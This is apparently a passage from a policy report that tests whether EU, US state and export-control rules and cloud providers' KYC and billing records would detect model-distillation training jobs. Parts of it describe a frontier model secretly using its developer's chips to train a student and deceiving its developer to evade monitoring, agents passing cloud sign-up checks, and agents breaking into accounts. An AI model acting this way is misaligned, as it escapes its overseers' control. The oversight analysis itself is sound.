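The EU's count for the 10^25 FLOP threshold is the most inclusive, covering even answers that the developer generated and threw away. Suppose the large job retrains a model like Qwen3-32B, whose pre-training took about 6.9×10^24 FLOP. The job adds about 10^24, and a teacher like DeepSeek-R1 would use another 3.7×10^23 to write the training data, for a total of about 8.2×10^24. If the developer kept only one answer in four, the total would be about 9.4×10^24. The European Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%, so a developer could honestly estimate this job as above or below the threshold.

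If the teacher is a commercial model, the developer may not be able to do this calculation, because it requires the teacher's active parameter count, which companies seldom publish.

In most cases, though, the sum will matter only to a company that also trained the original model. When a different company modifies a model, the Commission first asks whether the change is large enough to make that company a provider in its own right. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Qwen3-32B, a third is 2.3×10^24 FLOP. The large job would need 2.4 times as much compute to reach that threshold, and the small job about 1,200 times as much. The middle job, which retrains the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, would need six times as much to reach a third of that model's compute.

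If the large job trains a model from scratch, its developer has to document the model and publish a summary of the data. If the same developer spends the same compute on retraining Qwen3-32B, it has no such duties, even though the resulting model will probably be better. If a developer cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, a much lower threshold applies. For an original below the systemic-risk level, it is 3.3×10^22 FLOP, which the middle and large jobs both exceed. The duties can therefore depend on how well somebody else documented the starting model. The threshold for modifications is only a rule of thumb. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

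The Commission counts anything a provider does to its model after the large pre-training run, including distillation, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that distils its flagship into a cheaper version therefore has the same duties for the student model as for the flagship, but an outsider who trains a student on the flagship's outputs does not inherit those duties.

The three state laws use almost identical wording. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that later training could take a model over the threshold even if its first run stayed below it, and advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them.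 The laws are less clear on whether lightly fine-tuning another company's frontier model makes someone a frontier developer. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute, which suggests it does not.

The example jobs fall below the states' threshold whatever the answer. Even with Qwen3-32B's entire pre-training added, the large job comes to about 7.9×10^24 FLOP, a thirteenth of that threshold.

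### The distillation clause that New York dropped

New York's legislature at first included distillation in the law. The version it passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or a model distilled from one of those at a compute cost of over $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Another print of the bill in the New York State Senate put the $5 million test in the definition of a large developer instead.

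Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it placed broad duties on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". The amended law of March 2026 copied most of its definitions from California. It also dropped the distillation clause and the cost thresholds, as Cooley confirms. Summaries from the months in between, such as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), describe the clause as part of the law, so a compliance team working from one of them would be checking against a rule that no longer exists.

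The clause would not have covered any of the three example jobs anyway. A student model's final training run was to be priced at average published cloud rates, and at the two prices used earlier, the large job costs between $2.3 million and $4.0 million. A rate of about $7.50 per chip-hour would have put it over the threshold, but even then only "large developers" had duties, and they had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A developer specializing in distillation would have needed to run the large job about 25 to 45 times to qualify.

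The teacher also had to be a frontier model, and many good teachers are not. The largest Qwen3 model, which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters on each token, took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train by the rule of six. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, so distilling those would not have counted either.

The amendment also narrowed the incidents that a developer has to report. The 2025 version included unauthorised use of a frontier model, and theft or escape of its weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That might have covered mass collection of a teacher model's outputs through fraudulent accounts, as in the campaigns Anthropic described, so the teacher's developer might have had to file a report about a student run. The amended law requires a report of unauthorised access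 to weights only if it results in death or injury, and does not require one for taking outputs.

### The example jobs against each rule

The table uses each job's own training compute, except where a rule counts something else. "Short" gives the factor by which the job falls below the threshold.

| Rule | Line | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 FLOP | 50,000 times short | 1,000 times short | 100 times short |
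| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 5,000 times short | 100 times short | 10 times short |
| EU, the same line with a Qwen3 starting model and R1's outputs included | 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 times short | 5 times short | 1.2 times short |
| EU, indicator for a new general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | 50 times short | On the line | Over, by nearly 10 times |
| EU, modifying another company's Qwen3 model | A third of the original's compute | 1,200 times short | 6 times short | 2.4 times short |
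| New York's dropped distillation clause | $5 million | 600 to 1,100 times short | 12 to 22 times short | 1.3 to 2.2 times short |
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded), general models | 10^26 FLOP | 50,000 times short | 1,000 times short | 100 times short |
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded), mainly biological sequence data | 10^23 FLOP | 50 times short | On the line | Over, by nearly 10 times |

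The middle job comes to 9.6×10^22 FLOP before rounding. This is 4% below the EU's indicator, a gap well within the permitted error. Generating the teacher's outputs would more than double the total, but that compute does not count toward the indicator.

In the third row, the small job seems close to the 10^25 threshold only because its starting model was already close. The developer who fine-tunes that model adds less than a thousandth to the total and, under the one-third rule, is unlikely to count as the model's provider.

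Even with the extra stages from the earlier estimates (reinforcement learning, data generation and a failed run), the large job totals 2.4×10^24 FLOP, about one-fortieth of the states' 10^26 threshold.

### Reports depend on the developer

Under all of these laws, the developer calculates the total and decides whether to file. None of the laws requires cloud providers to check the figure, and any duties providers have towards their customers come from other rules. The thresholds therefore inform regulators only about runs by companies that count honestly and comply.

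A regulator that suspects a missing report has some tools. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and designate and fine a provider that failed to notify. Companies that build on a model can file complaints, and a panel of independent scientists can issue alerts. California protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of its law, and according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois provides confidential channels for employees' safety concerns. New York's amended act has no section protecting employees who report concerns. Most of these tools depend on an insider or a model that is already public. Estimating a released model's training compute from its test scores is unreliable, and probably more so for a distilled model.

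A company that openly trains the small example job on rented chips doesn't have to report it. A regulator that finds no report therefore can't tell whether the company was hiding something, hadn't read the law, or had nothing it was required to report.

An AI system that trains a student without permission could not file a report itself, but its developer might have to. All three states count it as a critical safety incident when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This could apply to a frontier model that secretly used its developer's chips to train a student, however small the job was. The developer would have to report the incident only after discovering it, and would have no duty to report if the model responsible had taken less than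 10^26 FLOP to train, though California and Illinois encourage voluntary reports in such cases.

### Whether compute is a good first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and so with risk. A developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training begins, which is not possible with test results or user numbers. Outsiders such as cloud providers can in principle verify it without seeing the developer's code. The thresholds are deliberately high. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small companies and lets regulators concentrate on the few that can afford to comply.

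Heim and Koessler see the compute threshold as an initial filter, after which evaluations of the model's capabilities should determine which safeguards it needs. They accept that the right threshold is uncertain. More efficient training is a reason to lower it over time, but regulators would have a reason to raise it if models above it turn out to be fairly harmless, or if so many developers cross it that oversight becomes expensive.

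The best-known objection comes from Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. Ansari summarizes Hooker as holding that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always bring more risk. A model's training total also leaves out what happens after training, including any extra computing time spent on each answer, which can often improve the model's performance. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that works longer on each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but 10^24 FLOP is the size of the large job.

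Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds. They argue that compute, though an imperfect proxy, can still be a useful first filter because closer evaluation follows, and that most AI regulation should not depend on compute. This is a good answer to the objection that thresholds catch harmless models, since the evaluation can clear them. It is a much weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach that evaluation. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and expect other kinds of regulation to deal with part of the problem.

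Distilled student models are a hard case for the argument that thresholds are difficult to get around. The reasoning is that a developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold will end up with a weaker and so less risky model, provided the design and training method stay the same. Distillation changes the method, and in the Qwen comparison it produced the better student with less compute.

A weak model can also exceed the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold. One example the Commission gives to justify that threshold is an unnamed language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, at 1.3×10^23 FLOP. Those figures match Qwen3's smallest model, which scored only slightly better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. The small job uses a fiftieth of the threshold compute, yet it could give new skills to a far more capable 32-billion-parameter model.

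The filter still gives a regulator some indirect information about students. A student rarely outperforms its teacher except on narrow tasks, so evaluating the strongest models gives some warning of what their students may be able to do later. But the warning is about capabilities in general and does not identify who is training a student, or where. The safeguards that a teacher's developer adds after an evaluation also do not automatically pass to a student trained by somebody else.

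In AGORA's copy of SB 53, California's legislature finds that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

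## Checking what a provider must know about its customer

A provider must learn something about its customers to get paid, even if those customers never file a report with a regulator. How much more it must learn depends on the law. The US government has been trying since 2021 to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but it apparently never completed the rule. A narrower duty has applied under export law since 19 November 2026. Suppliers of American AI chips, and the overseas data centres that use them, must establish whether large amounts of computing power will go to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. The large example job can fall under this rule if such a company runs it, but the small and middle jobs are too small to trigger it by themselves.

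### A general duty that stayed a proposal

In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to counter foreign hackers who rented American servers, often through resellers abroad, and moved on before investigators could trace them. The order directed the Commerce Department to require providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify the identity of foreign customers. In this basic cloud product, the provider rents out processors (including AI chips), storage and networks, and the customer decides what to run on them.

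President Biden extended the plan to AI training in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which directed Commerce to require the same providers to report foreign customers who train large models. Commerce included both duties in a proposed rule in January 2024.

Under the identity duty, a provider would have needed a written programme for checking foreign customers. It would have collected each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, identified the people who ultimately owned the account, and certified its programme to Commerce every year. American providers would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers ran such checks. The duty had no minimum rental size, so it would have covered even a foreign customer renting 64 chips for a day.

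The reporting duty was much narrower. A provider would have had 15 days to tell Commerce about a transaction that could result in a foreign customer training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Commerce was to define such models in technical terms. Until it did, Biden's order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100 chips. The large example job is below both thresholds by a factor of about 100.

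Under the proposal, Commerce would therefore have received no report of any of the example jobs, but providers would have had a verified name for each foreign customer that ran one. The proposal did not cover American customers, except that providers would have had to ask them enough to establish that they were American.

Trump's rescission of Biden's order in January 2025 removed the original mandate for the training reports. It left the 2021 order on identity checks in place, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule under it. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce. This also suggests that providers have no duty to report, since the bill would be less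 necessary if they did.

Voluntary reporting could help a provider that has become suspicious but worries about disclosing a customer's business. It would not require any provider to look for suspicious activity. American banks largely ignored even a compulsory reporting duty until regulators began to enforce it, so a voluntary system would probably produce few reports about jobs that look like ordinary business.

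### Renting what a company cannot buy

Export law offered another way to regulate the same providers. The United States restricts shipments of advanced AI chips to China, but for years those restrictions did not cover renting them. The law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not lawfully import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a data centre in a third country.

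The Remote Access Security Act would change the underlying statute so that Commerce could control remote use of a chip as it controls shipment. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it does not appear to have become law. Gottheimer and Moolenaar were still describing cloud access as a loophole that June. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 when it acted in November. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

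Meanwhile, Commerce had begun to attach customer checks to export licences. In January 2026 its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), eased its policy on selling certain chips to China. The change covered chips, such as Nvidia's H200, that fell below a set memory bandwidth and 21,000 total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse licences for these chips, but it would now decide case by case if the applicant met certain conditions.

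Some of those conditions concern cloud customers. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains that the exporter must give the bureau a list of intended remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent company is located, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The exporter must also verify that KYC checks, physical security, and limits on remote access and transfers of model weights are in place. This KYC duty has no minimum job size, but it applies only to particular chips sold under particular licences, so a customer renting H100s from a provider in Europe would not encounter it.

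### How the November rule works

The November 2026 rule covers far more data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing chip restrictions. It also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export regulation.

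The rule makes the right to ship a chip depend on who will later use it, but does not redefine renting as an export. Its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country in the bureau's Group D:5, which lists the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the facts does not exempt a company.

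This test depends on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of where the data centre is. Johnson describes the new restrictions as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries, but the rule's text reads "wherever located". A provider in Norway or Japan that relied on Johnson's description could wrongly conclude that the rule did not apply to it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that a data centre counts as significant when it gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. Sites count together if they are "linked", meaning that their operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit. Several buildings that a large cloud company runs as one service would probably count as one data centre, but sites belonging to unconnected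 providers would not, even if the same customer used both. The total therefore covers what a data centre or linked group supplies, and no one has to add up everything a customer rents.

It is less clear whether the customers of one data centre count together. The bureau's explanation refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If the total includes all covered customers, a provider that already serves several Chinese companies could need a licence because of one more small job.

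The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts supplying covered companies above the threshold, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. A provider therefore has to keep checking its customers after it buys the hardware.

Data centres that were already supplying covered companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The bureau will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security.

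The rule took effect as an interim final rule, without prior public comment. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold and the method of adding up sites could still change. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on both.

### Tracing a customer's owners

The bureau requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must find out whether anyone in a covered country owns any part of a customer or controls it, even through intermediaries. This is broader than the test for needing a licence, which depends only on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. For example, a provider would have to look into a Chinese minority shareholder even if the customer turned out not to need a licence.

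If a reseller rents the chips and passes them on, the provider also has to consider who ultimately uses them. That can be difficult even for governments. US officials suspect a company called Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips, and Johnson reports that some of the chips from its $12 billion in deals with Nvidia may have gone to China. Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, but *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), published the same day, calls it a Singapore company. A provider applying the headquarters test to such a customer would have to decide which description was right.

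The rule also now requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil. Commerce considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but Stan reports that they must file monthly reports to qualify. This part of the rule will give the government a better record of where chips are, but the record will not show who has rented them or what for.

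The due diligence concerns who owns the customer much more than what work the customer wants to do. A provider needs a licence to rent a thousand chips to a Chinese company, whether the company uses them to answer its users' questions or to train a student model. Only the exception for recommender systems depends on the type of work, and someone then has to establish that the chips run such a system. The bureau could learn from a licence application which company wants the computing power, and how much, before the service begins. That is more advance notice than the American state laws provide, although a licence for a thousand chips does not amount to a report of a training run.

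### What 12 million TPP can train

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. For an H100 handling 16-bit numbers, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 8-bit speed gives the same result, because the chip handles numbers half as long at twice the rate. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*, a guide to an earlier export rule that Commerce has since rescinded, implies the same value by equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The threshold in chips is then

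12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% utilization, these chips would deliver in 30 days

760 × 989×10^12 × 0.4 × 2.6×10^6 seconds ≈ 8×10^23 FLOP

Renting them for that time at $3.39 per chip-hour would cost about $1.9 million. Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are faster, but the FLOP per month stay the same because TPP measures speed directly. Training with 8-bit numbers could as much as double the FLOP per month.

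The next table applies the threshold to the example jobs, on the schedules used earlier. It assumes that a covered company runs each job and is the data centre's only covered customer.

| | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in the example schedule | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Total TPP | 1.0 million | 4.0 million | 16.2 million |
| Share of the threshold | 8% | 34% | 135% |
| Time the job would take on 760 H100s | Under 2 hours | 3.7 days | 37 days |

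The large job exceeds the threshold on its 27-day schedule. The threshold applies to a customer's computing speed, while the reporting laws apply to total computation, so the same job could stay below the threshold if the developer used fewer chips and took about ten days longer. Over a full year, a customer just under the threshold could perform about 9.5×10^24 FLOP, almost enough to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years.

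The extra stages of a student-training project make less difference under a threshold based on computing speed than they do to the total computation. Reinforcement learning, teacher outputs and a failed run raised the small job to about 75,000 chip-hours. That would take 64 chips seven weeks, but they would still be at 8% of the threshold because running them for longer doesn't change their speed.

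Even so, the November rule reaches much further below the frontier than the state laws do. It can require a licence for a cluster that would need a decade to train a model those laws cover. It does this by leaving out nearly all other customers. A French, Indian, Brazilian or American company with no parent in a covered country can rent any number of chips without falling under the rule. The six companies that US agencies have accused of distilling American models are all Chinese, so the rule targets the right customers in those cases. Whether it would have applied to their student runs depends on where the chips were, which the published accusations do not establish.

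The November rule also appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, despite the words "wherever located". The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip that stays in the United States goes through none of these. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, would bind American providers and cover foreign customers of every nationality. Because it is unfinished, a foreign developer that rents American chips in the United States may come under neither measure. The November rule also does not cover chips made without US technology, because export law gives Commerce no authority over them.

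### What providers ask for anyway

Most customers therefore face only the checks that providers run for their own reasons, mainly to make sure they get paid and to allocate scarce chips.

Amazon Web Services asks new customers for an email address, a name and postal address, a telephone number and a means of payment. It checks the email address and telephone number by sending codes. These steps show that someone controls an inbox, a phone and a card, but they don't establish who that person is. An ordinary sign-up does not usually involve proof of incorporation or the names of a company's directors and owners. The 2023 plan by Egan and Heim would have had providers check both against official registries, but only for customers nearing a frontier-scale threshold.

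The large clouds also set quotas, which limit how many machines of each type an account can run. New accounts at Amazon start with little or no allowance for servers with the most powerful AI chips, and the customer has to ask for more. Google Cloud gives free trial accounts no AI chips and has other customers apply for a quota. A provider may ask what the machines are for before it approves a request. It is mainly trying to avoid unpaid bills and running out of machines, so a plausible commercial answer, such as "fine-tuning a language model", is likely to be enough. For the small example job, that answer would also be true.

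H100s usually come eight to a server, so the small job needs eight servers, the middle job 32 and the large job 128. Even the small job would exceed a new account's quota at a large cloud, and an employee or an automated system would have to approve an increase. An established technology company's existing quota may already cover eight servers.

Smaller specialist firms vary more. Some sell clusters only by contract, after dealing with the customer directly, while others rent single servers to anyone with an email address and a card or prepaid balance. A customer can put the small job's bill of $4,600 to $8,100 on a company card. The large job costs millions of dollars and ties up a thousand chips for four weeks, so a provider has good reason to want a signed contract and evidence that the customer can pay. The chip shortage in 2026 has probably made such contracts more likely, because customers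 who cannot find chips on demand have to reserve them.

A provider is likely to know the legal name of a customer running a larger job, even if no law requires it to. It has less reason to find out who owns the company, and no commercial reason to tell a government what it learns.

### When the customer is an AI system

An AI system acting alone cannot pass a check that requires its own passport or company registration. Where a provider asks only for an email address, a phone number and a payment, the system still needs money, a number that can receive codes, and enough standing with the provider to get a quota. In April 2025, RepliBench evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models could complete many of the separate steps of copying themselves to new machines but struggled with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. By the end of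 that year, the Institute put success rates on self-replication tests at around 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. Models have improved a great deal since, so their difficulty with KYC checks in April 2025 is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

Fraud by people is also a reason to be cautious about sign-up checks. The campaigns to collect Claude's outputs used thousands of fraudulent accounts. However, those accounts bought answers from a model rather than renting chips, and a provider has more at stake when it rents out a cluster.

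If the system rents chips in somebody else's name, an identity check at least gives investigators someone to question. Under proposals to register AI agents, the provider could also check an agent's credential, but only if the owner had registered the agent and the agent presented the credential.

An agent that uses its own developer's account does not have to pass any check. The provider verified the developer long ago, the contract is genuine, and the quota may run to tens of thousands of chips. If the developer is American, the November rule does not apply to the job, because the customer is headquartered in the United States no matter who started the work. More thorough KYC would only confirm that the account belongs to the company named on it. To find the job, someone would have to look at activity within the account.

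An identity check made when an account was opened doesn't help if the account is later stolen, because it still shows the rightful owner's details. Breaking into accounts is now a realistic skill to expect of AI agents; CyberScoop has reported that California is suing OpenAI over a summer "hacking spree" by its agents. Quotas offer more protection. Many accounts have no allowance for eight servers of H100s, and a sudden request for them gives the provider a reason to contact the owner. If the account already has the allowance, the owner may not learn of the job until the bill arrives.

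## Reading bills and usage records

A provider can use its billing and usage records to calculate the most computation a customer could have performed. Working out what the computation was for is much harder, and each provider's records cover only its own customers.

### What the records contain

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. They found that providers already collect most of the following data for billing and maintenance, without opening a customer's code or files.

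| Record | What it suggests about the job | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips | How fast the customer could compute | Whether the chips worked on one job or many |
| Hours | With the chip count, a ceiling on total computation | How busy the chips were |
| Network between servers | Fast links allow many chips to train one model | Simulations and large models serving users need fast links too |
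| Storage | Very large files at regular intervals fit training, because developers save their progress in case of a crash | Other work produces backups as well |
| Traffic in and out | Training usually loads its data and then exchanges little with the outside, while a chatbot exchanges text all day | Some training also needs outside connections |
| Power | Whether the chips were working or idle | How much they computed, since power does not rise in step with work |

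Chip counts and hours are the most dependable figures, because the provider allocates the machines and records how long they are used. Only some providers collect readings from inside a server, such as how busy each chip is. Most cloud customers rent a virtual machine, which runs under the provider's control software. A customer who rents "bare metal" is responsible for all the software on the server, so the provider can measure less, although it still controls the network.

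### Calculating compute from a bill

Applied to a bill, the earlier formula for training compute gives both an upper bound and a likely value:

upper bound = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second

likely value = upper bound × utilization

If the provider records how busy the chips were, it can use the measured utilization; otherwise it has to assume a figure.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers reserve groups of H100 servers for a fixed period. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, reservations longer than 14 days come in whole weeks, so the large job's 27 days on 128 servers would become 28. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gives a rate of $41.528 per server-hour in most US regions, in a price list due for an update in October 2026. The bill would be

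128 servers × 672 hours × $41.528 ≈ $3.6 million

for about 688,000 chip-hours. Working backwards from those hours gives

688,000 × 3,600 × 989×10^12 ≈ 2.45×10^24 FLOP at most

2.45×10^24 × 0.4 ≈ 10^24 FLOP as the likely value

The upper bound assumes 16-bit numbers. Using the chip's 8-bit speed instead gives a firm ceiling of 4.9×10^24 FLOP, twice as high. That is about half of the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, so the provider can rule out a run of that size on these chips without knowing anything about the job. By the same method, it can rule out 10^23 FLOP, the EU's lower threshold, for the small job, whose ceiling is about 10^22. The middle job has a ceiling of 4.8×10^23 and a likely value of about 10^23, so the provider cannot tell from the bill whether the job passed the lower threshold.

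The ceiling covers everything the customer did with the chips, so any single job could be much smaller. Some of the hours may also have gone unused. In an AWS sample bill for four servers over two days, for example, the customer pays for 192 server-hours but runs the machines for 188.

An investigator who has only the payment amount, for example from a bank record, can estimate much less. At the market range of $2 to $12 per chip-hour, $3.6 million would buy between 300,000 and 1.8 million H100-hours. Knowing the provider narrows the range a great deal. At AWS's listed prices, the older A100, the H100 and the newer B200 offer nearly the same peak speed per dollar, so the ceiling for $3.6 million is between about 2.3×10^24 and 2.7×10^24 16-bit FLOP, whichever chip the customer rented.

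### Why the same bill could come from serving users

A company could run up the same bill as the large training job, with identical chips, hours and price, without training anything. It could use the 1,024 chips for 28 days to answer questions with a 32-billion-parameter model. Each token would take about 2 × 32 billion = 6.4×10^10 FLOP. At an assumed utilization of 10%, the chips would process about 3.8 trillion tokens, or 137 billion a day. If an average exchange took 1,000 tokens, that would be 137 million exchanges a day, which is plausible for a popular chatbot.

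The product the customer chose doesn't settle whether they are training a model either. Google Cloud recommends its largest reserved clusters both for pre-training foundation models and for running them across several servers. Its shorter reservations are for pre-training, fine-tuning, large simulations and inference (running a trained model).

Total traffic is also a poor guide to whether a customer is training a model or running a chatbot. At about four bytes per token, the large job's 5 trillion training tokens come to 20 terabytes of text, and the chatbot's exchanges come to 15 terabytes. The timing differs more, because a developer can load training text before the run begins, whereas users send questions at all hours. This difference shrinks if the student model's teacher runs on another company's machines and responds during training. If the teacher runs on the same rented chips, its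 outputs need not cross the provider's outer network.

A project to train a student model can also include both inference and training. Generating the teacher's outputs is inference, and in the earlier estimate for the middle job it took more chip-hours than training the student. A provider could correctly identify that stage as inference and still not know what the outputs were for.

### Quotas, reservations and contracts

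A cloud provider may notice a customer's request for chips before any of them start running. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default allowance of zero for the server family that includes its H100s. A customer requesting more names the type of machine and its intended use, which AWS can compare with later activity. However, AWS also raises these allowances automatically as usage grows, so an established customer may never have to ask.

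Reservations have separate limits. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* allows up to 64 servers in one reservation and 256 across an organisation. Those 256 servers hold 2,048 H100s, twice as many as in the large job's example schedule and enough to finish that job in about two weeks. Customers can book up to eight weeks ahead, or start within half an hour if chips are free, but they must pay in advance and cannot cancel. AWS Fundamentals, an independent guide, lists a default limit of zero H100 reservations per account, so new customers have to request an allowance for reservations too.

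Google Cloud lets customers reserve up to 80 machines for up to 90 days without using any quota. That is enough for the middle job's 32 servers, but not for the 128 in the large job's example schedule. The large job's developer could use 80 machines for about 44 days instead, or arrange a bigger reservation through Google's sales staff. Google Cloud's *Capacity overview* directs customers who want more than 90 days to their account team. *Reserve capacity through your account team* explains that Google drafts the request, the customer reviews and submits it, and Google then decides whether to approve it.

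| | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and time | 8 for a day | 32 for 11 days | 128 for 27 days |
| AWS reservations needed | One, about $8,000 | One, about $350,000 | Two, about $3.6 million |
| Share of AWS's 256-server limit | 3% | 13% | 50% |
| Google's 80-machine limit | Within it | Within it | Over it, unless the run takes longer |
| Likely appearance | An ordinary small purchase | A cluster request, perhaps with a question about its purpose | A large contract that sales staff know about |

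The small job would be hard to pick out because it needs fewer chip-hours than the order in AWS's sample bill, which is for four servers for two days, or 1,536 chip-hours. The middle job costs enough for a provider to care whether the customer can pay, but one standard reservation covers it.

A salesperson who arranges the large job knows its size, its dates and the customer's name. The job still doesn't count as noticed in the sense used here, because nothing about the purchase calls for an explanation. AWS lists model training and fine-tuning first among the common uses of these reservations. The salesperson would need a reason to doubt what the customer said, such as a company with no known AI business or a use that doesn't match the declared purpose.

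### What one provider cannot see

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates billing records as ready to use for oversight today but finds them incomplete. Each provider has data only on its own services, and none can see chips that a developer owns.

Resellers make it harder to trace who is using the chips, even within one provider's data centre. Suppose a reseller rents 1,024 H100s for a year and lets them out to twenty companies. The provider sends the reseller the same invoice every month, whether one company is using all the chips for a large training job or twenty are running chatbots. Network records might show which servers were exchanging data and so probably working together, but not which company was using them. The reseller's invoices to its own customers contain that information. A regulator would have to follow the chain of contracts down to the company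 that used the chips, and the chain may cross a border.

A similar problem arises when a developer rents a large cluster for a long period and divides it among its own teams. A cluster of 10,000 H100s provides about 88 million chip-hours a year. The large job would use 0.8% of them, the middle job 0.08% and the small job less than 0.002%. None of the three would change the bill, because the developer pays for the chips whether it uses them or not. If the developer owns the cluster, no outside provider sends a bill.

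The relevant record in both cases is the log of the developer's scheduler, the program that queues jobs and assigns chips to them. A typical log lists who submitted each job, how many chips it used, and when it started and stopped. That is enough to calculate a ceiling for each job, which cannot be done from a cloud bill. But the log belongs to the developer, and it covers only work that went through the scheduler. Other teams waiting for chips might also ask about the large job, because it would take up a tenth of this cluster for four weeks. The small job would use 64 chips for a day, and probably nobody would miss them.

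Heim and colleagues argue that oversight should treat a company's internal use of chips like a customer's, so that a developer cannot escape it by owning the hardware. They warn that a company acting as both developer and provider has a strong incentive to report falsely, and they suggest protecting whistleblowers and, where necessary, sending inspectors. Biden's rescinded executive order required owners to report the existence and location of very large clusters, which would have given inspectors a list of places to visit. The example cluster here is a tenth of the size that would have required a report.

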